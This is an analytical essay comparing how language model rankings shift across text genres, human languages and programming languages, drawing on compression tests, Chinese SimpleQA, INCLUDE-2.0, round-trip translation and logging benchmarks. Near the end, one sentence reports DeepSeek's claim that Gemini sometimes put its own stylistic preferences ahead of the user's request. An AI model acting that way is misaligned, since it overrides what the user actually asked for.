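Gemma-4-31B has the best overall score of the 80 models. It beats Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on all four kinds of general text and all five kinds of code, ties on biology papers and loses on the other four sciences. Gemma needs 19% fewer bits than Qwen for the non-English articles, while Qwen needs only 3% fewer than Gemma for the mathematics papers. About two fifths of Gemma's overall lead comes from the non-English category.

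Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B tie overall only because their strengths on different kinds of text offset each other. Qwen3 needs 7% more bits than Llama for news, and Llama needs 7% more than Qwen3 for Python. Llama does better in six categories and Qwen3 in eight. The tie also depends on how many categories each genre has. If science, code, encyclopedias, news and fiction counted equally, Llama would lead with a score of 7.57 to Qwen3's 7.80 (lower is better).

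Among the 18 models of about its size, Apertus-8B has the lowest rate on non-English articles and the highest on mathematics papers. Its rate on the non-English articles is also lower than that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has four times as many parameters.

Tan and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 points means little. The larger reversals recur on other text. On Uncheatable Eval's leaderboard, which uses a different sample, Gemma still beats Qwen3.5 on fiction and non-English text and loses on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B still beats Qwen3-8B on news and loses on Python. RWKV, an open project that develops its own models, found the same pattern on older text for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. On the leaderboard, Apertus is still the best model of its size on non-English text, but LFM2.5-8B now does worse on mathematics.

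### Genre profiles of model families

The 18 models with 6.7 to 9.0 billion parameters show each family's strengths more clearly, because size matters little among them. These ranks for eight of the 18 are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Fiction | News | Non-English | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Marin-8B | 4 | 2 | 15 | 7 | 13 |
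| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7 | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 18 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Apertus-8B | 15 | 10 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Falcon3-7B | 16 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 16 |

The Qwen models are strongest on mathematics and code and rank in the lower half on news. Release date alone does not explain this pattern. Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, predicts the news of July 2026 better than Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026 (8.23 against 8.60), and nearly matches it on fiction, but needs 32% more bits on Python. Qwen's developers probably favored code and science over journalism in their training data.

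Spark-X2.6-4B's rankings on Uncheatable Eval's leaderboard vary even more by genre. It has only 4 billion parameters but ranks fifth of the 95 models on Python, ahead of Gemma-4-26B. It ranks 65th on English fiction.

RWKV models are recurrent, meaning they carry a fixed-size summary of what they have read, whereas most language models use attention to look back at every earlier token. RWKV models had the lowest rate on English fiction in all four size groups that included one. The 13-billion-parameter RWKV model came second on fiction among all 80 models, behind Gemma-4-31B. Tan is also a co-author of the RWKV-7 paper, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), so the claims about this family are worth checking against the full results. Tan and colleagues write that RWKV often leads models of similar size on non-English text. That holds in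 three of four size groups in their main table of 25 models, but in only one of the four when all 80 are included. Two of the three leads disappear because the full set includes smaller Gemma models that the main table leaves out.

The earlier RWKV paper also shows that a profile can change from one version to the next. On text from after January 2025, Peng and colleagues found that an RWKV-7 model needed 7% fewer bits than Qwen2.5-1.5B for fiction but 26% more for Python. Both models have about 1.5 billion parameters. On the text from July 2026, a newer RWKV-7 model of the same size still needed 7% fewer bits than Qwen2.5-1.5B for fiction, and it needed 1% fewer for Python. The size and basic design had not changed, so the improvement in code must have come mainly from training.

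Rankings can also change with text length. Tan and colleagues gave 54 of the models up to 32 kilobytes of each scientific paper and measured the rate at each position. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B was 0.07 points better than Qwen3-8B between the first and second kilobyte, but 0.37 points worse between the sixteenth and thirty-second. Both models improved as they read more, but Qwen3 improved faster. The English fiction samples in the main test are at most about 15 kilobytes, much shorter than a novel, so RWKV's lead on fiction might shrink over a whole book, though nobody tested this.

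### How genres can be correlated and still produce different rankings

Tan and colleagues grouped the 14 categories into five text types: science, code, encyclopedias, news and fiction. Across the 80 models, compression rates on any two types were strongly correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the highest was between science and code. One genre therefore seems nearly as good as another for ranking models.

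Most of this correlation comes from size, which improves a model's predictions of every kind of text. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the compression rates on all 14 categories together:

compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

P is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 8.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 7.1% for 8 billion and 6.5% for 31 billion, and it accounts for 91.5% of the variation among the 80 models. The difference of 0.60 between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on news determines which of the two is better, but it hardly affects a correlation over the whole range, because rates on news run from 7.46 to 11.44.

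Tan and colleagues then removed the effect of size. For each text type they calculated the rate that one would expect from a model's size and subtracted it from the actual rate. The difference is called a residual, and a negative residual means that the model predicts this type better than others of its size. They then correlated the residuals between text types:

| Text types | Correlation of residuals |
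|---|---|
| Science and code | 0.84 |
| News and fiction | 0.81 |
| Encyclopedias with news or fiction | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Encyclopedias with science or code | 0.32 to 0.41 |
| Code and news | −0.015 |

A model that is unusually good at science for its size is usually good at code too, and one that is unusually good at news is usually good at fiction. But being good at code for its size doesn't help predict how well a model will do on news.

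The paper's main text defines the residuals as differences from what a model's overall score would predict, but a chart caption defines them as differences from what its number of parameters would predict. Only the caption fits the results. If the residuals were measured against the overall score, a model that beat its own average on science and code would have to fall short elsewhere, and some of the correlations would be clearly negative.

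Comparing the ranks of the 18 similar-sized models provides a check that needs no fitted curve. Spearman's rho is 0.84 between news and fiction, 0.64 between mathematics and Python, 0.06 between news and Python, and 0.02 between news and mathematics. With 18 models, unrelated rankings would typically give values within about 0.24 of zero, so the first two correlations are clearly real and the last two are no different from chance.

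The raw correlations and the residuals are compatible because they are useful for different choices. A test on almost any genre can guide a choice between a 1-billion and a 30-billion-parameter model, but someone whose computer can run only models of about 8 billion parameters needs a test on the genre they will use.

Size also explains the variation among models much better in some genres than in others. It accounts for 93.5% of the variation on biology papers but only 59.4% on non-English encyclopedia articles. Results on those articles depend heavily on the languages in a model's training data, which differ widely between developers. OLMo-3-32B has a rate of 9.24 there, compared with 7.05 for Apertus-8B, which has a quarter of its parameters.

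The tokenizer matters less here than it does for information capacity. With the effect of model size removed, the correlation between compression rate and average bytes per token is between −0.25 and 0.23 in 13 of the 14 categories. The exception is non-English articles, where it is −0.53, so models with larger tokens for non-English text also tend to compress it better. Larger tokens may help directly, or developers who train on more non-English text may also give it more of the tokenizer's vocabulary.

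### Compression rates and exam scores

Tan and colleagues also tested all 80 models on MMLU's 14,042 multiple-choice questions, without examples, and took the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer. Spearman's rho between accuracy and the compression rate on science and code was −0.88 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.78), so models that compress technical text better tend to answer more questions correctly.

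Larger models are better at both tasks, which weakens this as evidence for genre rankings. The correlation was between −0.85 and −0.88 for each of the nine science and code categories, and −0.87 for all 14 categories together. If the correlation came mainly from knowledge of a particular field, the categories would probably differ more. Tan and colleagues do not report the correlation controlling for model size, which would show whether compression also helps to rank models of similar size.

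All 80 models are base models, so their ranking on Python files may not match how well post-trained Qwen or Llama models rank at writing working programs.

### One score for all languages other than English

The only non-English category in Uncheatable Eval combines encyclopedia articles in many languages. Tan and colleagues balanced the sample so that no language dominates it, but they publish only one score for the whole category, so models can't be ranked on Chinese alone. Llama-3.1-8B scores 7.45 in this category and Qwen3-8B scores 8.12, where lower is better, although Llama-3 came last on the Chinese web pages of Yuan and colleagues. Both results could be right if Qwen3 is better in Chinese and worse in most of the other languages. Token size also affects the ranking by Yuan and colleagues far more than it affects compression rates.

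Larsen (2025), in *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression*, shows that scoring a language separately can reveal a different ranking. He tested base models on Danish, English and Python and published results for six of them; lower percentages are better. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the best of the six on Python (3.47%) but the worst on Danish news (10.79%), where Gemma-3-27B was the best (8.55%). Munin-7B-alpha, a Danish model based on Mistral-7B, beat the much larger Mistral-Small-24B on Danish news (9.47% to 10.42%) but lost to it on Python (5.30% to 4.05%).

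Larsen found little new Danish text beyond news and encyclopedia articles, so he added e-books from his own collection that are hard to find online. This also limits contamination, but nobody else can check the results because he does not publish the text. Like Yuan and colleagues, he gave each model chunks of 1,024 tokens, counted with that model's own tokenizer, so small differences in his table are uncertain. The differences of one or two points between Qwen3 and Gemma on Danish are too large to come from the chunking.

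## Questions in English and Chinese: language skill or local knowledge

How well a base model compresses Chinese text does not show how well the finished model answers questions in Chinese. Question-answering tests measure that more directly, but a model may fail a Chinese question because it reads Chinese badly or because it never learned the fact, and its score is the same in both cases.

### Chinese SimpleQA

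SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions in English. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, chose questions with a single indisputable answer and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4, looking for ones it got wrong.

In the same month, November 2024, *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented 3,000 questions of the same kind in Chinese. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen. A language model first wrote 10,000 questions and answers from reference texts such as Wikipedia. The researchers then discarded about 37% as too easy, because GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus all answered them correctly. Automatic checks removed another 2,840. Two people independently looked up the answer to each remaining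 question, and a third settled disagreements. Each question had to have only one correct answer, and one that would not change over time. A question about the year the emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne did not qualify, because he took it twice, in 1435 and 1457.

He et al. compared the models' ranks on the two tests. ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k rose from 12th in English to 2nd in Chinese, and GPT-4 fell from 3rd to 9th. OpenAI's o1-preview was first on both. Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and Yi-Large, all from Chinese companies, also did better on the Chinese test.

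Question selection probably does not explain these changes. Wei and colleagues' method would, if anything, have lowered GPT-4's score in English, where it still came third. The Chinese difficulty filter removed the same number of correct answers from each of the four models it used, so it could not change their order. Other models, such as Doubao, may have gained a little, because they might have answered some of the discarded questions wrong.

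The comparison shows that a model's English rank is not a reliable guide for choosing a model to recall facts in Chinese. It does not show that Doubao understands Chinese better than GPT-4, because the two tests differ in the facts they ask for as well as in language, and either difference could have changed the ranks.

Ranks on such tests also depend on how willing a model is to guess. He and colleagues rank by an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

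F-score = 2 × correct × correct given attempted / (correct + correct given attempted)

Claude-3.5-Sonnet declined 27.4% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1.4%. Among the 17 closed models, Claude-3.5-Sonnet ranked tenth by the share of all questions answered correctly, eighth by F-score and third by the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

### Local facts within one language

Comparing the test's scores by topic is a first way to separate language skill from knowledge, because every question is in Chinese and only the subject changes. The table gives F-scores for six open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

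| Model | Chinese culture | Engineering and technology |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 28.8 | 32.0 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 25.5 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 24.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.5 | 22.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B trails GLM-4-9B by 9 points on engineering and by 20 on Chinese culture. Poor Chinese could explain the engineering gap, but not why the culture gap is so much larger. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a Chinese company, ranks first of the six models on engineering but fourth on Chinese culture, so results also differ between developers in the same country.

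Questions on Chinese culture explain little of the swap between Doubao and GPT-4. They make up only 323 of the 3,000 questions, and Doubao also leads GPT-4 by 11 to 20 points on each of the other five topics. Some of those topics also contain local facts. On the test's website, He and colleagues list a sample question under natural science about the meaning of the code U6 in the Chinese Library Classification (water transport), though another question under that heading asks for the fifteenth decimal digit of pi.

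An experiment with a search engine gives better evidence that the test mostly measures memory. When He et al. gave the models search results along with the questions, the gap between GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-3B shrank from 42.4 points to 9.3. The small model could evidently read Chinese well enough to find most answers in the search results, but it lacked the facts without them. Llama or Mistral models of that size might read Chinese less well, so the result may not hold for every model family.

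### Current models on both tests

Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later made *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question version of the English SimpleQA, by removing wrong labels and redundant questions and balancing the topics. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on this version and on Chinese SimpleQA for two of DeepSeek's own models and five competitors, all set to reason at length.

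| Model | SimpleQA Verified (English) | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | 76.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1 | 78.9 |

Without the last row, the two rankings are nearly the same (Spearman's rho = 0.89). Claude swaps places with GPT-5.4, and GLM-5.1 with Kimi K2.6. Both swaps reflect tiny differences in score. Claude leads GPT-5.4 by nine questions out of 1,000 in English, and GPT-5.4 leads by about 12 out of 3,000 in Chinese. None of these models moves nearly as far as Doubao, which rises ten places.

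DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks last of the seven models in English but third in Chinese, and including it lowers rho to 0.57. At maximum effort, it also beats the larger V4-Pro without extended reasoning in Chinese, by 78.9 to 75.8, but loses to it in English, by 34.1 to 45.0. The same developer made both models, so the developer's country cannot explain this reversal.

DeepSeek's larger model probably has a smaller lead in Chinese because the Chinese questions are easier. With lengthy reasoning switched off for both models, the larger one leads by 21.9 points in English but only 4.3 in Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the larger model's advantage on knowledge tests to its greater number of parameters, which let it retain more facts. SimpleQA Verified seems to test rarer facts that only a large model stores, while the Chinese questions now seem easier for all seven models, whose scores lie within 11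 points of each other, compared with a range of 41 in English. Chinese SimpleQA has also been public since 2024, so some models may have scored higher because its questions were in their training data.

Leaderboards maintained in China do not necessarily test Chinese. *OpenCompass* (2026), which describes a widely used Chinese evaluation platform, reproduces an academic leaderboard with Gemini 3 Pro first at 81.32, GLM-5 second at 78.98 and GPT-5 third at 78.84. Each score is the plain average of six tests of instruction following, expert knowledge, mathematics and programming. None of the six is a test of Chinese, so GLM-5's narrow lead over GPT-5 does not show which is better in Chinese.

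### The same question in two languages

The most direct way to separate language from knowledge is to ask a model the same question twice, once in the original language and once in translation. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Most come from school and university exams, professional certification exams and local licensing tests such as driving tests. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

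They also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge that each one needs.

| Type | Answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The same everywhere | Mathematics, physical laws, formal logic |
| Region-conditional | Depends on the country or legal system | Speed limits, voting ages |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place, well documented in English | Capitals, major wars |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place, found mainly in local sources | Traditional instruments, regional dishes |

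If a model answers region-agnostic questions correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese, the problem is probably its Chinese rather than its knowledge of the subject. Region-embedded questions also require local knowledge, so a model might get them wrong even if it reads the language perfectly.

GPT-5.5 assigned these labels and translated every question into English. Two people independently labelled 100 of the questions as a check. They agreed with each other on 76%, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on about 80% on average. The labels are therefore about as reliable as human ones, though many questions near the boundaries could belong to either of two types. Nobody checked all the translations.

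The table shows accuracy on all question types, averaged so that each language counts equally.

| Model | Original language | English translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | +6.2 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 59.9 | 60.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 58.6 | 62.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 58.3 | 59.1 | −0.8 |
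| Llama 3.1-70B | 54.5 | 59.2 | −4.7 |
| Aya Expanse-32B | 48.0 | 55.1 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | −12.3 |

Qwen 3-32B does better than Gemma 3-27B on questions in English but worse on the same questions in their original languages. Across all 19 open-weight models in the main results, the rank correlation (rho) between the two rankings is about 0.91, so most models keep roughly the same place. Llama 3.1-8B moves furthest, from 13th in English to last in the original languages.

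Apertus-8B predicted non-English encyclopedia articles better than Qwen3-8B in Tan and colleagues' test, but it does worse on these exams. It answers 38.0% of the questions correctly in the original languages, compared with Qwen3-8B's 54.5%, and trails by about as much in English. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in knowledge and post-training, including the ability to answer in the required format.

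### Why Qwen and Gemma change places

The four question types show how much of the reversal between Qwen 3-32B and Gemma 3-27B is related to local knowledge. These are Gemma's leads over Qwen, in points.

| Question type | Original language | English translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | +0.9 | −2.4 | 3.3 |
| Region-conditional | +2.6 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| Region-anchored | +5.8 | +0.6 | 5.2 |
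| Region-embedded | +3.8 | +0.4 | 3.4 |

Gemma gains 3.3 points on Qwen when region-agnostic questions, which need no local knowledge, are asked in the original language instead of English. The gain is about the same on two of the three other question types. (The overall averages change by only 2.6 points, presumably because some languages lack questions of some types.) Most of the reversal therefore seems to come from how well the two models handle many languages, though there may be an extra effect on well-documented facts about particular places.

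Romanou and colleagues make a similar calculation for every model. They take the questions that a model answers correctly in English and find the share that it gets wrong in the original language. They do this separately for questions with regional content and for region-agnostic ones, and subtract the second share from the first:

Δ = D(regional) − D(agnostic)

For Qwen 3-32B, Δ is 32.7% − 26.9% = 5.8 points, the largest of any model. The subtraction is meant to remove general difficulty with the language, so a positive Δ indicates local facts that the model can recall only in English. Δ is positive for 16 of the 20 open-weight models tested. Because it is small for every model, Romanou and colleagues conclude that general language difficulty matters more.

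Guessing could produce much of what remains. A model that knew the answers to 62% of the region-agnostic questions and 42% of the regional ones, and guessed at the rest, would score about 72% and 57%, close to Qwen's English results. About 13% of its correct answers on the first set would be lucky guesses, and about 26% on the second. If the model guessed afresh in the other language, it would get three out of four of those lucky answers wrong, which would make Δ about 9 points, more than the 5.8 observed. Real models probably do not guess independently in each language, so the true effect is smaller, but a positive Δ is still only weak evidence that a model can recall some facts only in English.

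### Frontier models and the cost of translation

On questions with regional content, all four leading closed models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11.0 points. The exceptions were Gemma 3-27B and Gemma 4-31B.

Closed models may have learned local facts from local sources and recall them more easily in the language of those sources. That would not explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash also does better in the original language on region-agnostic questions, scoring 81.1% against 75.5% in English. A physics question should not become harder in English, the language with the most training text. The translations may have damaged some questions. Language and linguistics is the largest subject, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Polish grammar may make little sense in English. Some models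 may also have seen the original exams online, which would help only when the wording is the same.

Either problem would lower English scores, so Gemini's advantage in the original languages is probably smaller than it looks, and Llama's disadvantage larger. GPT-5.5 may have had a small advantage in English because it wrote the translations. It ranks first in English by only 0.1 points.

Every model did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by about 14 points on average for both closed and open-weight models. Skill in a language can't make up for facts missing from the training data. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group do no better than chance in either language. Such questions made up 13.6% of the questions about fixed local facts, but 34% of those from Ghana and 30% of those from Nigeria. China is not among the 18 countries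 with the highest shares.

It is less clear whether larger models close the gap between English and other languages. Romanou and colleagues fitted a statistical model to open-weight models' answers to region-agnostic questions. Larger models were more accurate. For a model of average size, the odds of a correct answer were about 31% lower in the original language than in English. The estimate of how the gap changes with size was slightly positive, which would mean the gap narrows as models grow, but its uncertainty range was −0.21 to 0.45, so the gap could also widen.

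The results for individual model families give more reason to think that the gap narrows as models get larger. On region-agnostic questions, it falls from 9.2 points for Gemma 3-4B to 4.0 for Gemma 3-27B, from 9.6 for Qwen 3-8B to 7.3 for Qwen 3-32B, and from 16.3 for Llama 3.1-8B to 10.1 for Llama 3.1-70B. It also falls for Aya Expanse and stays at 9.2 for Apertus. The fitted model also included much smaller Gemma and Qwen models. If these scored close to chance in every language, their gaps would be small too, which could hide the trend among larger models.

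### The best model for each language

Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average in the original languages, but another model scores higher on 36 of the 91 sets of questions. Only eight of these differences are statistically significant. In Kannada, for example, GPT-5.5 scores 78.37% and Gemini 78.19%, a difference of one question out of 541. In English translation, GPT-5.5 leads overall, but another model scores higher on 63 of the 91 sets, which is unsurprising because its overall lead is narrow.

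The ranking of models in a typical language is close to the overall one, with a median rho of 0.95. The mean is lower, at 0.86, because almost every model fails in a few languages. In Oromo, spoken in Ethiopia, rho is 0.007, but the best model there, Gemma 3-4B, scores only 27%, so the models are all guessing and their ranking should not be expected to match the overall one. Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish, yet no model scores above 31.7% in it, which suggests faulty questions or answers.

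Of the 12,425 Chinese questions, 12,005 come from mainland China, 405 from Hong Kong and 15 from Singapore. Averaged over the models, accuracy on mainland questions with regional content was 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English. This was the largest advantage for any country in the comparison, whose other languages are Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese. On the Hong Kong questions, accuracy was 1.2 points lower in Chinese, though that figure is based on only 263 questions. A single score for Chinese therefore combines opposite effects. Hong Kong has long used English in government and education, so English sources may cover its local facts better.

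The published results do not include each model's score on the Chinese questions. Chinese is also missing from the lists of the ten languages whose rankings agree most and least with the overall ranking, so its rho must be between 0.63 and 0.98. Romanou and colleagues plan to release every model's answers, which would let anyone rank the models on Chinese alone.

They also warn against comparing accuracy between languages, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty.

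### Translated questions and native questions

INCLUDE-2.0 translates local questions into English, whereas most earlier multilingual tests translated English questions into other languages. Translating from English is cheap and gives every language the same questions, but those questions still cover the subjects that the English authors chose.

Developers often use translations of MMLU as a multilingual test. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of MMLU depends on local knowledge. It sampled 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and at least three people reviewed nearly every question. They judged that 28% of the 2,850 questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. One subject, Moral Scenarios, explicitly asks for judgments by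 American moral standards. A Chinese translation of MMLU is therefore partly a test of American history, law and customs.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in 42 languages on the whole sample, on the questions without cultural content, and on the culturally sensitive questions. The ranking on questions without cultural content differed from the whole-sample ranking by an average of 3.4 rank changes and 3.7 positions, and the ranking on culturally sensitive questions differed by an average of 5.7 rank changes and 7.3 positions.

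This difference overstates the role of culture. The questions without cultural content make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the ranking on the full sample. There are only about 790 culturally sensitive questions, which makes the ranks on them less stable. The mix of subjects also differs, with humanities making up 56% of the sensitive questions and science and mathematics making up 45% of the others. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at history would rank differently on the two sets even if culture played no role.

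Translated tests may also add little information to the English originals. The three base models compared in *DeepSeek-V4* score 87.8, 88.7 and 90.1 on MMLU, and 87.9, 88.8 and 90.3 on MMMLU, its translation into 14 languages. On MultiLoKo, which uses local questions in 31 languages, the same models score 38.7, 42.2 and 51.1. They rank in the same order on all three tests, but the gap between first and last is about 12 points on MultiLoKo, compared with about 2 on the other two.

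### Round-trip translation

Even native questions may measure little besides knowledge. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that popular multilingual tests measure mathematics and factual recall instead of language ability. They tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in one version that reasons at length and one that does not, on MT-AIME24 (competition mathematics problems in many languages) and the first version of INCLUDE. They compared the results with scores on English tests of similar skills and with ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

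| Comparison | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 and English competition mathematics | 0.94 |
| INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro (English exam questions) | 0.83 |
| MT-AIME24 and LMArena ratings | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE and LMArena ratings | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation and LMArena ratings | 0.94 |

Versions that reason at length scored much higher on the mathematics and knowledge tests, but users often did not prefer them. Skorobogat and colleagues classified by hand the errors that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B made in 11 languages. On the mathematics test MT-AIME24, all its errors in French, Russian and Thai were failures of reasoning. On the knowledge test INCLUDE, more than 96% of its errors in Chinese and Bengali came from missing facts rather than misreading the question. The models reasoned mostly in English, whatever the language of the question.

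The evidence for the correlations is thin. With six models, rho equals 1 − Σd²/35, so a rho of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbors. Only six of the 720 possible orders would match at least that well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But unrelated rankings of six models typically give a rho within about 0.45 of zero, so the values of −0.09 and −0.26 cannot show that the tests have no relation to users' preferences. The six models also come from only three families, and two versions of one model are far from independent. The low correlations may mostly reflect the single fact that lengthy reasoning helps with exams and does little for votes.

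INCLUDE-2.0 suggests that the argument holds mainly for strong models. Llama 3.1-8B answers 53.8% of the region-agnostic questions correctly in English and 37.5% in the original languages. Both versions require the same facts, so language must explain much of the difference. A large Qwen model may read questions in 11 languages almost perfectly, while a small Llama model reads questions in 91 languages badly. A multilingual exam then measures mostly knowledge for the first model and a mixture of knowledge and language skill for the second.

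Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation as an alternative. A model translates an English text into another language and back, and a second model judges the result against the original. Nobody has to write reference translations, and the judge only has to read English. Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, has 200 texts, including scientific abstracts, slang, and passages that depend on politeness or implied meaning. Each text passes through chains of four languages before it returns to English.

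The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A translation passes if it scores at least 80. The table shows what percentage of texts passed for some open-weight models. The East Asian chain is Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and the Central European one is Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish. The last column averages an African and a South American chain that include languages with little training text, such as Amharic and Guarani.

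| Model | East Asia | Central Europe | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 93.5 | 93.5 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.5 | 90.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.0 | 62.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.0 | 79.5 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.0 | 75.5 | 0.8 |

Qwen3-235B beats Gemma-3-27B by 13 points in the East Asian chain but loses by 17 in the Central European one. This fits the compression results, which suggested that Qwen3 is stronger in Chinese and weaker in many other languages, and INCLUDE-2.0, where Gemma gained on Qwen in the original languages. The three methods share almost no test material, so their agreement is better evidence than any one of them. The three strongest models are nearly tied in the first two chains, but their order reverses in the low-resource chains, where Gemma-4-31B leads despite being far smaller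 than Qwen3.5-397B.

Round-trip translation can hide errors because the same model translates in both directions. It may undo its own mistakes on the way back, and a stilted, overly literal Chinese sentence may return as perfect English. Skorobogat and colleagues tested this with 480 difficult translations, including idioms and ambiguous sentences. Model rankings stayed close to those of the main benchmark, with rho between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the category. The ranking is therefore stable, but the test does not show that the intermediate Chinese is good, because the judge never reads it.

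The chains also give no score for Chinese alone, since a text that fails in the East Asian chain may have failed in Japanese, Korean or Russian. Skorobogat and colleagues used single languages, including Chinese, for the comparison with LMArena, but they combined seven of them into one score.

Translating into Chinese also differs from writing in it. In DeepSeek's own comparison on everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4-Pro won 62.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 34.1%, although Gemini scored higher on Chinese SimpleQA. DeepSeek says that Gemini sometimes put its own stylistic preferences ahead of the user's request. Neither a test of facts nor a check that meaning survives translation into Chinese and back would detect that fault.

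## Rankings across programming languages

Compression rates measure how well a base model predicts existing code, but programmers mostly want new code that works. Much of a source file, such as brackets, imports and repeated names, is easy to predict. A model can therefore have a low average loss on Python and still get a crucial line wrong.

Tests of programming ability run the model's program on hidden inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The pass rate, or Pass@1, is the share of tasks in which the model's first program gives the right output on every test. Pass@8 counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. One wrong line can make a program fail, so small differences in accuracy per line become large differences in pass rate. If a model gets each line of a 50-line program right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole program is right 61%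 of the time (0.99^50). At 98% per line, that falls to 36%.

Repository-level tasks are closer to professional work. The model receives a bug report and an existing project, often with thousands of files. It usually works inside an agent, a program that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. Its score then depends on the agent and the project's build system (the tools that compile and test the code), as well as on how well the model knows the programming language.

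### Logging statements in six languages

Developers add logging statements to a program so that it records what it is doing, and they read these records when something goes wrong. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, tested seven models on this narrow task. They took 60 open-source projects, ten for each of six languages, removed one logging statement at a time from a function, and asked the model to put it back. The test set has 6,419 such cases. The score is

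score = P × (0.5 + 0.25 × F + 0.25 × C)

P is the share of statements the model places within one line of the original position and in the same block of code. For these statements, F is the share that use the same logging tool as the original, and C averages how well the severity level, wording and recorded variables match. Nobody runs the code, so the score measures agreement with the original developer, and a sensible statement in another place counts as an error.

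Average scores ranged from 0.56 in Java to 0.38 in JavaScript, but the ranks changed little:

| Model | Java | Go | C++ | C# | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
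| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

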